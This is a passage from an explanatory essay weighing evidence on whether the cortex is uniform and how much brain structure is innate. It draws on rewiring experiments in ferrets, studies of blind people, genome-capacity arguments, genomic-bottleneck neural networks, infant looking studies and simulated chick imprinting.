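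Some of the steps in between exist within the cortex. Marcus and colleagues cite evidence that the closer two areas are, the more similar their gene activity is. Spine counts rise between the primary visual area and the visual areas that receive signals from it, and an earlier study found only subtle electrical differences between neurons in the parietal and prefrontal cortex of macaques. If the cortex changes gradually from one end to the other, and each area along the way works, many of the differences between areas look like settings. But some changes are abrupt. The neuron count more than doubles in the primary visual area, and the map of 180 areas described earlier relies on sharp borders.

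All these comparisons use averages over many cells, so they could miss the differences in fine wiring that Marcus and colleagues suspect. According to figures in Harris and Shepherd's review, a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, which could connect to one another in about 10 billion ways, but only about a billion synapses. By one estimate, more than half of those synapses come from neurons elsewhere, and two connected neurons usually share four or five. That leaves roughly 100 million connected pairs, or one in every hundred possible pairs. Two areas could have the same classes of cell and the same average rate of connection between classes, but differ completely in which one per cent of pairs they connect.

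To settle this, researchers would need to map every connection in samples from distant areas of the same primate's brain, for example a cubic millimetre each of the primary visual and prefrontal cortex. They could then match the neurons by class and test whether one set of wiring rules, with different numerical values for each area, accounts for both maps. If it does, cortical uniformity would be much better supported. If the prefrontal map contains arrangements entirely absent from the visual map, such as a patch that selects which other patch to read from, that would strengthen the case for specialised circuits.

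Researchers would need maps from newborns as well as adults, because learning changes wiring and a difference between adults could be the result of experience. They would also need recordings, since a map of connections does not show how strongly a synapse acts or how it changes with use. Harris and Shepherd suggest a method that is already practical, in which researchers make the fibres arriving from one place sensitive to light, switch them on with a flash, and measure the response in each class of cell. Repeating this in many areas would show whether the same classes receive the same kinds of input throughout the cortex, which was unknown in 2015 even for the three broadest classes.

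## Does its input decide what a cortical area does?

If one learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex, what an area does should depend mainly on its connections. For example, an area that normally handles sound should be able to handle sight if signals from the eyes reach it early enough. Researchers have tested this by redirecting nerve fibres and moving pieces of cortex in very young animals, and by studying people who grew up blind or lost part of the brain early in life.

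An area can respond to a new kind of signal without doing anything useful with it. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) propose a strict standard for deciding whether an area has taken on a new function. The area must receive an input it did not have before, perform a computation it does not perform in an ordinary brain, and thereby change what the animal or person can do. They conclude that no known case meets this standard.

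### Rewired ferrets

Signals from the eyes normally reach the cortex through the visual part of the thalamus, and signals from the ears through the auditory part. In one-day-old ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT cut the auditory thalamus off from the ears and destroyed the superior colliculus, which also receives fibres from the eyes. Some fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The auditory thalamus kept its connections to the cortex, so the primary auditory area now received signals from the eyes. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the approach was first used in hamsters, and similar surgery can lead fibres from the eyes to the part of the thalamus that handles touch.

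The inner ear sorts sounds along a single line from low to high pitch, and the auditory area normally contains a map of pitch. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (1990) reports that in the rewired ferrets this area contained a two-dimensional map of the retina instead.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked in rewired ferrets for a finer feature of visual cortex, its map of edge angles. In a ferret's visual cortex, cells that respond to edges at the same angle sit together in patches, and patches for different angles meet around points called pinwheels. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired and three normal adult ferrets and imaged the surface of the cortex. The rewired auditory area also had patches and pinwheels, and its cells distinguished angles as sharply as cells in normal visual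 cortex. But its map was less orderly, with larger patches and 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex.

The long sideways connections within the area had changed too. When the researchers injected a tracer at one point, it labelled about 12 clusters of connected cells in both the rewired area and visual cortex, but only about four in normal auditory cortex. The clusters in the rewired area were larger than those in visual cortex but smaller than those in normal auditory cortex.

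Sur told MIT News in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that the environment does not "write on a blank slate". His main evidence is the rougher map, but a different input signal could also produce one, even in tissue with no built-in bias. Most of the fibres that reached the auditory thalamus came from a different type of retinal cell than those that supply the visual cortex.

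A map does not show that the animal sees with it, so Sur's group also rewired ferrets in only one hemisphere. *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (Mind Hacks, 2006) describes how the researchers trained the ferrets to go left when a light stimulated the normal hemisphere and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could detect. The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound.

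Makin and Krakauer report that when the researchers then destroyed the visual thalamus, this did not significantly change the animals' responses to light. Destroying the rewired auditory area nearly eliminated those responses, although the animals still responded to sound. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell fine stripes from coarse ones, but could not see stripes as fine as normal vision allows.

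Marcus and colleagues have three reservations about treating these experiments as proof of a uniform cortex:

- The experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which may all share a design for recognising patterns. Areas in the frontal lobe may be quite different.
- The rewired auditory cortex kept some of its own properties, and the animals' vision through it was imperfect.
- Nobody connected the eyes directly to the cortex. The fibres found their way partly by following chemical cues that the visual and auditory regions share, and these cues might not work as well if researchers tried to direct the fibres to the prefrontal cortex.

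In 2014 they knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. Makin and Krakauer still considered the outcome of such an experiment an open question in 2023.

Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input and a new map, but doubt that it had a new function, because detecting a light is a generic task that does not require a map of angles. Telling fine stripes from coarse ones goes beyond detection, but it does not require such a map either. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets already respond to light. These responses could have given the rewired area a head start, though Sharma and colleagues detected no visual response when they imaged the primary auditory area of two normal ferrets.

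Sur's group proposed that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense supplies their input, and Makin and Krakauer agree. This view weakens the case that an area can acquire a completely new function but strengthens the case for uniformity, at least among the primary sensory areas.

### Transplanted cortex

Another way to change an area's input is to move the tissue. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary and Brent Stanfield exchanged pieces of cortex from fetal rats between the visual region and the region for touch and movement. Young cells in layer V of both regions send fibres towards the spinal cord, but the visual region later loses them. The transplanted tissue followed the pattern of its new region, so visual tissue kept these fibres in the touch and movement region, and tissue moved the other way lost them.

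In 1991 Schlaggar and O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from late fetal rats into the touch area of newborns. In rodents this area contains barrels, clusters of cells in layer IV that each serve one whisker. The transplants received fibres from the touch part of the thalamus and formed barrels.

These experiments show that tissue from one area can develop the anatomy of another, but not whether the animals felt normally with the transplants. When Mary Barbe and Pat Levitt transplanted limbic cortex, which is involved in emotion and memory, very young tissue adapted to its new location, while slightly older fetal tissue kept its original molecular identity. So some regions of cortex acquire a partly fixed character before birth. This is consistent with what Marcus and colleagues suspect, that sensory areas are easier to exchange with one another than with the rest of the cortex.

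### The visual cortex of blind people

More than a third of the cortex in primates is associated with vision. In people born blind, this tissue never receives its usual signals, but it is active when they read Braille, listen to speech or locate sounds.

To test whether Braille reading depends on this activity, researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts the cortex below with magnetic pulses. Blind readers made twice as many errors with pulses to the back of the head as with pulses directed into the air. Makin and Krakauer point out that this effect was larger than the effect of stimulating the area that receives touch from the reading hand. They consider this a warning sign, since the visual cortex should not contribute more to touch than the touch area does. Later work found that stimulating the visual cortex also disrupts blind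 people's processing of word meanings, so the pulses may have impaired the readers' language rather than their touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other areas.

Roy Hamilton and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2000. A woman who had been blind from early life read Braille fluently until strokes damaged the back of her brain on both sides. Afterwards she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them. A single case cannot show which of the damaged areas she needed, or whether she needed their tissue or the fibres passing beneath it, but her loss of reading is hard to explain if the activity in her visual cortex had no function.

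Language is the most surprising use of this tissue because it is so unlike vision. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that, in people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond more strongly to meaningful words and grammatically complex sentences than to simpler material. Those with greater activity there also do better on grammar tasks. Other parts respond to arithmetic, more strongly as problems get harder. Similar language tasks do not engage the visual cortex of sighted people. The responses to speech and mathematics are stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults.

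Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins, concludes that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that an area can take on a wide range of unrelated functions. In her account, when no signals arrive from the eyes, signals from the frontal lobe and other higher areas dominate the developing visual cortex and recruit it for their own functions. Deafness may not affect the auditory cortex in the same way. *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex* (Duymuş, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the visual cortex of blind people joins the set of regions that respond to many kinds of demanding task, but that the auditory cortex of deaf people does not.

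In echolocation, practice may matter as much as blindness. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale played two expert echolocators recordings of outdoor clicks with and without the echoes. The echoes increased activity in the primary visual area but not in auditory cortex. In 2024 Liam Norman, Tom Hartley and Thaler trained 12 blind and 14 sighted adults in echolocation for ten weeks. Across the two groups, the primary visual area responded more to echoes after training. Sound can therefore come to activate this area in adults with normal sight, which suggests that a route for sound already exists. Neither experiment shows that the activity helps anyone to echolocate.

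Practice could also explain other abilities. Blind people are better on average than sighted people at feeling fine patterns, but in one experiment the difference disappeared after up to four days of training. Three people born without eyes had a better sense of touch than most sighted people, yet the maps of the fingers in their touch area were normal. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (2024) notes that blind children learn different skills from the start. For example, a blind baby recognises her father by his footsteps rather than his face. Blind and sighted adults therefore differ in what they have learned as well as in their sensory input.

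### The same task through another sense

Many areas of the visual cortex keep their usual task in blind people, using signals from another sense. An area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and moving touch in blind people. An area that responds to the sight of bodies responds when blind people feel models of hands.

Sensory substitution devices convert a camera image into sound or touch. After long training with one, people born blind can recognise the outline of a body, and the body area responds to it.

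Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which researchers recorded patterns of activity in the lower part of the visual cortex while blind people heard sounds associated with different categories of natural object and sighted people saw pictures of them. Categories that produced similar patterns in blind people tended to do so in sighted people too. The visual cortex of sighted people also carried some of this information about sounds, but more weakly.

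Researchers can test this causally in deaf cats by cooling a small area of cortex, which switches it off temporarily. Cats born deaf were better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of the visual field and at detecting motion. Cooling an auditory area that normally locates sounds reduced their ability to locate lights to the level of hearing cats. Cooling a different auditory area did the same to their detection of motion. Neither procedure affected the sight of hearing cats. The study compared only three deaf cats with three hearing ones, but an experiment on another auditory area that locates sounds had a similar result.

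Cooling the primary auditory area, by contrast, had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. In the ferrets, this area became necessary for sight, probably because their auditory thalamus received fibres from the eyes, whereas deafness alone did not create such a pathway. Changing what an area receives through its main route had a much greater effect than silencing that route.

### Reading and faces

Reading is a useful case because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a circuit for it. Yet most readers have a small area that responds strongly to written words, at about the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere. In a 2016 study, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The area appeared between the two scans. The connections of each child's cortex at five, which the researchers estimated by tracking how water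 moves along nerve fibres, predicted where the area would be at eight. The children's responses to pictures at five did not predict its location.

So an area can acquire a learned specialty at a location that its earlier connections help to determine. Five-year-olds have had years of speech and sight, which may have shaped those connections. But Saygin's group later found that in newborns, activity at the future reading site was already more closely linked to the language areas than activity in neighbouring visual regions was. The site also seems not to depend on sight. It responds when blind people read Braille, though researchers dispute whether it processes the form of the words in that case. It also responds in sighted people who have learned to read Braille by touch.

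Faces are a harder case, since recognising them mattered to our ancestors and a specialised circuit could have evolved. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and had the human carers wear welding masks. In scans published in 2017, these monkeys lacked the patches of cortex that respond to faces in other monkeys, but they had patches for other categories, and their maps of the visual field were normal. The researchers propose that the maps exist at birth and that what an animal looks at determines what each part of a map comes to respond to. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly stimulate the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze.

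The face-deprived monkeys did not prefer to look at faces either, which suggests that the preference is learned. But Yoichi Sugita had reported in 2008 that monkeys reared without faces did prefer them when they first saw some. Both studies used few animals, and the conflict remains unresolved.

Xiao and colleagues cite work in which people born blind touched faces, and the region that responds to faces in sighted people responded. This is compatible with the monkey results, because a blind person has touched many faces and listened to many people. Seeing faces is evidently not necessary for the area to develop, but some experience of faces may be. The finding is harder to explain by the direction of gaze, and it suggests that connections to other parts of the brain also help determine where the area forms.

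### Language after early brain damage

In most people, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere. Some children who have a stroke in that hemisphere around birth still develop normal language, and scans show that they use areas in the right hemisphere that mirror the usual language areas on the left. Makin and Krakauer also describe a person born without a left temporal lobe, whose language areas were all in the right hemisphere.

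When language develops in the right hemisphere after early damage to the left, the surviving areas may be increasing a contribution they would have made anyway, rather than taking on a new function. Scans of typical adults show that the right-hemisphere counterparts of the left's language areas also respond to language, though less strongly, and some healthy people use mainly the right hemisphere for language. Early damage to the right hemisphere can also impair language development.

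Most children who have a stroke around birth still develop lasting difficulties with movement, thinking or behaviour. If any part of a young cortex could do any job, other tissue should compensate more often. Adults who lose language after a left-sided stroke also begin to use the right hemisphere for it, but they recover much less than children do, so some of the flexibility depends on age.

### Strengthening or a new function?

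Makin and Krakauer argue that in all these cases the connections and abilities already exist in a weak form, and that losing the usual input or practising a skill strengthens them. They illustrate this with mice in which researchers had destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Some cells in neighbouring patches also respond to that whisker. After the injury, no additional cells began to respond to it, but the existing ones recovered, and their responses became stronger when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

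They also argue that the usual way of mapping the cortex exaggerates change. Researchers often label each point with the finger that produces the strongest response there. Suppose a point responds with strength 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger, so they label it "index finger." If they numb the index finger and compare only the others, the label changes to "middle finger," although the point's response to that finger is still 6. In a nerve-block experiment, leaving the index finger out of the analysis of scans made before the block produced a "takeover" that looked the same as the one after it.

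Amputation was the most famous example of such a takeover, because in monkeys that had lost all sensation from an arm, the hand area responded to the face. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) tested this in people by scanning three adults before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. They moved their fingers before the operation and tried to move the missing ones after it. A computer program trained on the earlier scans could identify which phantom finger they were moving with about 90% accuracy in two participants and 67% in the third, well above chance. The lip area did not spread into the hand area. Scans of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier looked similar.

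The study is small, but it avoids the main weakness of earlier work, which was comparing amputees with other people. It shows that an adult's hand area keeps its organisation without signals from the hand. But the area has not lost all its input, because it still receives signals from the rest of the brain whenever the person tries to move the hand. Schone and colleagues also note that other researchers have seen remapping after amputation in children.

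Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's standard as reasonable for proving reorganisation in the strict sense. But they doubt that stronger versions of existing responses can explain why the visual cortex of blind people reacts to the grammar of a sentence or the difficulty of a sum. A general rise in activity would not be so selective. They still use the word "reorganisation", but only for changes in when an area is active and what it works with, without claiming that it computes something new.

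*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) complicates the question of what counts as the original state. The researchers scanned 475 infants about two weeks old, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults at rest, and measured functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two areas rises and falls together. In sighted adults, the visual areas were more closely linked to the areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, they were more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex.

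The infants resembled the blind adults. Their secondary visual areas were more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex, and their overall pattern of links correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and 0.52 with that of sighted adults. The primary visual area was in between. Blindness therefore does not have to create the link to the prefrontal cortex, which supports Makin and Krakauer's view that the input is not new. But sight seems to weaken that link, so experience also shapes the sighted adult brain.

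Other features did change with blindness. In blind adults, each visual area was much more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex in its own hemisphere than to that in the other, whereas infants resembled sighted adults. In adults, the parts of the visual cortex that respond to language in blind people were linked most closely to the language areas of the prefrontal cortex. The infants did not have this pairing, which may develop with experience, though the researchers warn that adult maps may not fit infant brains well enough to reveal it.

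### How the three views read the evidence

The evidence suggests that genes and early development lay down most of the long-range connections, and input then shapes what each area does with them. Xiao and colleagues report that even people born without eyes have links between the primary visual area and its neighbours that follow the layout of the visual field. Within that framework, experience produces the reading area, the balance between the visual cortex and the rest of the brain, and apparently the face patches of monkeys. Two areas can be functionally connected without a direct fibre between them, so the infant scans are better evidence of how the areas work together than of the wiring itself.

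Cannell can accept this account, because his general learner also starts with a rough architecture. His view also allows for areas that keep their task in blind people, because an area connected to the parts of the brain that guide movement could learn to track motion from whatever signals it receives. He most needs evidence from tasks other than sensing. Grammar processing in the visual cortex of blind people would be a strong example if researchers could show that their understanding of language depends on it.

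Marcus and colleagues can reply that nearly all the successful exchanges involve sensory areas, which they expect to recognise patterns in a similar way. For them, the question is whether a sensory area could take over an operation such as variable binding, and no experiment has shown that it can. The evidence is less favourable to the evolutionary psychologists' stronger claim that the brain has ready-made faculties. An inborn face area should not need experience of faces, yet none appeared in the monkeys raised without seeing them. Evolutionary psychologists could still argue that an inborn area needs experience to develop or survive, which is consistent with Arcaro and Livingstone's results.

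Byrnes's view fits the evidence most easily, since he already holds that genes fix the large-scale wiring and that the cortex learns the rest. It could also explain why an animal would look at the right things, since inborn circuits outside the cortex could direct its attention towards faces. Sugita's results with monkeys fit that idea, but Arcaro and Livingstone's do not.

Two kinds of experiment would help most. Researchers could scan blind babies repeatedly from birth to see when their visual cortex starts responding to language, and whether its link to the prefrontal language areas appears first. They could also try to route visual fibres to a frontal area in a newborn animal. If that area developed a usable map of the visual world, the main objection to the ferret experiments would no longer hold. If it received the signals but could not use them, Cannell's general learner would probably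 be confined to part of the cortex.

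## How much is fixed before learning starts?

The rewiring experiments show what a patch of cortex can become, but not what it contains when the first signals arrive. All sides agree something is already there, because a learner with no prior could learn nothing. They disagree about whether genes supply only the machinery for learning or also knowledge, such as what an object is. One approach is to ask how much information the genes can hold.

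### The genome cannot list the connections

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits to specify. The whole genome therefore holds about 6.2 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte.

The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. A full list of its wiring would have to name the target neuron of every synapse. If we keep halving a group of 86 billion, we reach a single neuron after about 36 steps, so each name takes about 36 bits:

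100 trillion synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 million billion bits

3.6 million billion bits ÷ 6.2 billion bits ≈ 600,000

A list of every connection in the human brain would need about 600,000 times more space than the genome has, even if the genome did nothing else and the list left out how strong each synapse is. Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, but its rounded figures give about 600,000. A bigger genome would not help much. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, and 40 human genomes would still be about 15,000 times too small.

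A tiny animal's genome could hold a complete list of the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table recording whether each one connects to each of the others would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

The calculation rules out only a list of individual connections. The human brain could still start out with structure, because a short rule can determine any number of connections. Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons, each with its own combination of ten molecular tags that are either present or absent. A table of all possible connections has about a million entries. The rule "connect two cells if their first five tags match" fills in every entry, and it would work just as well for a billion neurons. This rule produces only isolated groups of 32 cells, which would not make a useful brain. It is an open question whether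 rules not much longer than this can produce a useful skill.

Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning, because many animals are competent almost immediately. A colt walks within hours and a spider can hunt from birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador regards evolution as a second, slower kind of learning, which has extracted regularities from the lives of many animals over hundreds of millions of years. The small size of the genome may help, because it favours general wiring rules over ones that suit a single situation. One of his examples is the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex, so he can accept that the cortex is largely uniform and still reject the idea that the brain starts as a blank slate.

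### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

Zador's group then tested whether a short set of rules can encode a specific skill. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses two artificial networks. The larger one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one, which represents the genome, takes the tags of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

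The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce its weights. They used the small network's imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. In the end, the small network could generate a large network that worked before it was trained on any examples.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before any learning | Score after ordinary training |
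|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Nearly the trained score | About double the untrained score |

Random weights would score 10% on the digits and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to that level, so the skill depended on which neurons were connected, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak connections. In BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

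Simulated cheetahs also benefited from starting with a compressed network. Those trained from random weights often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding on their backs, while those that started with a network compressed only 4.9-fold ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the cheetahs with compressed networks ran poorly at first but adapted much faster than the others, which had to unlearn their odd movements.

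Compression helped less with later learning. On the photographs, compressed networks started with a higher score but then improved at the same rate as any other network with that score. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers did help, mostly because of the early layers, which detect simple features. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. This suggests that if evolution has built knowledge into the cortex, it is more likely to be in the early sensory areas than in the areas for abstract thought.

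*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the method in which the small network gives a range of probable strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value, which is closer to how brains develop. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to recurrent networks, whose signals loop back so that they can retain information about earlier inputs. On both of the paper's tasks, networks built from a small genome coped better than directly trained ones as the problems got harder, and had far more compressible weights.

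These compression ratios are well short of 600,000, but the brain may not need a proportionately larger genome. In this scheme, the smallest possible genome depends on the number of tags. Ten tags can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 37 are enough for 86 billion. The small network for digits had 1,973 numbers, which at 32 bits each take up about 63,000 bits, or a hundred-thousandth of the human genome. The genome therefore has space for many specific skills, and its size is not an argument against the inborn faculties that Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker propose.

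The experiments don't show that evolution could find such rules, because Shuvaev and colleagues passed what each network had learned back into its genome, which real animals cannot do. They argue that natural selection can have a similar effect over time by favouring animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly, until the behaviour is largely inborn.

### What newborns seem to know

The best-known case for inborn knowledge in people is the theory of core knowledge, which the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed and set out in *What Babies Know* (2022). Spelke holds that infants have a few ancient, specialised systems, including ones for objects, number and agents. The object system represents things as connected wholes that move along unbroken paths and affect each other only on contact. The number system estimates quantities, and the agent system treats people and animals as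 pursuing goals.

Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block, with only its two ends visible. When they took the block away, the babies looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if the two pieces surprised them. In a 2009 study of number, Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues reported that babies about two days old who heard sequences of 4 or 12 sounds looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes.

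Byrnes has three possible replies to such findings: the behaviour isn't real, the baby had already learned it, or the cortex doesn't produce it. Each finding needs to be checked against all three.

Newborn imitation is weak evidence for anything inborn, because researchers disagree about whether newborns imitate at all. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths, and they later reported the same in newborns, the youngest 42 minutes old. If so, babies could match a face they saw to their own, which they had never seen. But babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and music, so the gesture may just be a sign of interest. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks with 11 gestures and objects. The babies were as likely to make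 a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing that gesture. Meltzoff and others criticised the methods and found imitation of tongue movements when they reanalysed the data. A 2021 review of 336 results found an imitation effect on average, but its size depended on which group of researchers had done the study.

Even a real behaviour may be learned. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, which they have heard for months in the womb. Understanding of goals may depend on early practice. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys, which babies of that age can't otherwise do. Babies who had used the mittens then treated another person's reach as aimed at a particular toy, and babies without practice did not. But later work with Spelke found that babies of this age could do so without practice if the toy visibly changed when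 the hand touched it, so the question is still open. The two-day-olds in the number study had little time to learn, but babies hear repeated sounds before birth. For objects, the evidence from newborns is mixed. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the rod experiment with newborns, who looked longer at the single rod, the opposite of what the four-month-olds did. A later study with a different kind of motion did find signs of the ability at birth.

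The eyes also supply training data before birth. Spontaneous waves of activity sweep across the retina and help the visual system develop. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. The networks learned to represent images as similar if they were less than about a third of a second apart. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later ones to shapes, and the region of the image that influenced each unit grew from layer to layer, as in newborn animals. None of this happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

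The experiment shows only that learning would be enough to organise the visual system, not that brains do it this way, so the researchers go too far in concluding that genes need not have a central role. Genes also build the retina that makes the waves, so even in their account evolution supplies the training data, and the process is both innate and learned.

### Newborn movement and the cortex

In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the brainstem and other structures below the cortex control newborns' movements. Researchers infer what babies know from how they move their eyes, suck and reach. If the cortex doesn't yet control these movements, they are poor evidence of knowledge in the cortex.

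The animal evidence is clearest in rats. *More Than a Small Brain* reports that the spinal cord produces the first movements before birth, and that brainstem centres start to drive the limbs around birth. The motor cortex does not produce movements until about 25 days after birth, and it lacks an adult-like motor map until about day 60. Some complicated behaviour does not need the cortex at all, since young rats still played together after Jaak Panksepp and colleagues removed it soon after birth. In humans, babies who have had a stroke in the motor cortex of one hemisphere often move both arms normally at first, and the weakness becomes noticeable only months later.

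This argument has limits, because a motor cortex that does not yet produce movement can still receive signals, and other parts of the cortex may be further along. In 2019 Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded brain waves from the scalps of babies one to four days old. They found a stronger response, apparently from the cortex, to face-like patterns than to the same patterns upside down. So a newborn's cortex seems to register something about faces. But the recordings can't show whether the cortex makes the baby look at faces, or whether it learned the pattern in the baby's first hours of sight.

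### Chicks raised in artificial worlds

Researchers can't control everything a human baby sees, but they can with chicks, which walk on their first day. The psychologist Justin Wood hatched and moved 35 chicks in darkness, then raised each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on something they see early in life and stay close to it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. The chicks tended to stay near the familiar object even when it was shown from 11 new angles, although the unfamiliar object often looked more like the image they had grown up with. In 2013 he concluded that the newborn brain has built-in machinery for recognising objects.

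His group has since changed its mind, after Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built copies of the chambers in a video game engine for *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They moved a virtual camera around each chamber and trained networks on the unlabeled images. The networks learned to tell the two objects apart from new angles. Depending on the learning method, the first set scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that learned from the order of the images also did well and badly on much the same angles as the chicks. The 80,000 training images were equivalent to about four hours of a chick's life. The researchers now conclude that chicks are born with a general ability to learn from how views change over time.

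The networks had an advantage over the chicks, because the researchers usually measured what the networks had learned by training a small classifier on labelled pictures of both objects, and the chicks never had labels. Most of the networks still passed a test without labels, in which they had to reconstruct the familiar object more accurately than the new one.

The study also measured how well a built-in structure performs without training. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every point of an image. With random weights, a 10-layer version scored 60.1% and a 34-layer version scored 76.1%. After training by one method, the smaller network rose to 88.9%, while the larger gained only 4.2 points. So an architecture with no knowledge of particular objects can produce much of a skill that might look like inborn knowledge.

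In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), the same group asked how a chick that has seen one object can sort new ones by shape instead of colour. Large enough transformers learned to do this from a simulated chick's views. They failed when the images came in random order, and mostly failed when the virtual chick could not move its head or jumped from place to place. Real chicks also need suitable experience. They fail to recognise an object properly from new angles if it has moved too fast or jerkily, and *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that they do not recognise line drawings of objects they can recognise when the surfaces are solid. If chicks were born with a system ready to recognise any object, these changes should disrupt their recognition less.

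But when trained on ordinary video, the transformers kept sorting by colour unless the researchers removed the colour from some images or altered it at random. A simulated retina that saw colour only in a small central region, as human eyes roughly do, had the same effect. General learning was therefore enough only when the images were filtered in a useful way. In people, the eye does some of this filtering, and genes determine its design.

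The gap between animals and machines was largest when the machines had to act. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put 312 simulated agents in virtual chambers and rewarded them for finding anything new. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. Of the chicks, 87% recognised their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents, and 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object because it looked more like the view they knew. The agents also differed from one another much more than the chicks did. The agents' small vision networks may explain part of the gap, but a reward for novelty is also nearly the opposite of imprinting, which draws a chick to something familiar. A better-chosen inborn drive might close much of the gap, as Byrnes's division of the brain into a learner and a set of inborn goals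 would predict.

Similar methods now work with video from children. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of recordings from cameras worn by 34 children aged from about five months to five years. The network was given one frame and a tenth of a later one, and was trained to predict the rest of the later frame. To find an object, the researchers moved one small patch of the image and checked which other parts the network predicted would move with it. These parts usually made up the whole object, much as Spelke defines one. The network was also more than 90% accurate at identifying which of two points was further away, and a version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

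This makes it more plausible that children learn what an object is, but it doesn't show that newborns do. The recordings begin at five months, and infants show the ability in the rod experiment before that age. The children also chose where to look, and the researchers supplied the procedure that turned the network's predictions into objects. The tests did not cover the understanding that hidden objects still exist, which is central to Spelke's theory.

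### What survives

An animal that shows a skill within days of birth may still have learned it, and the chick simulations make that explanation much stronger than it was in 2013. This helps Cannell's case for a universal learner that starts with a small prior, but that prior must now include a suitable eye, a learning rule that uses time, and probably a source of training before birth. The evolutionary psychologists' view is also still possible, since the genome has space for inborn faculties, but it lacks a clear case of specific knowledge in a newborn's cortex. The genome also has space to specify the different circuits that Marcus and colleagues propose, but the newborn studies don't show whether those circuits exist.

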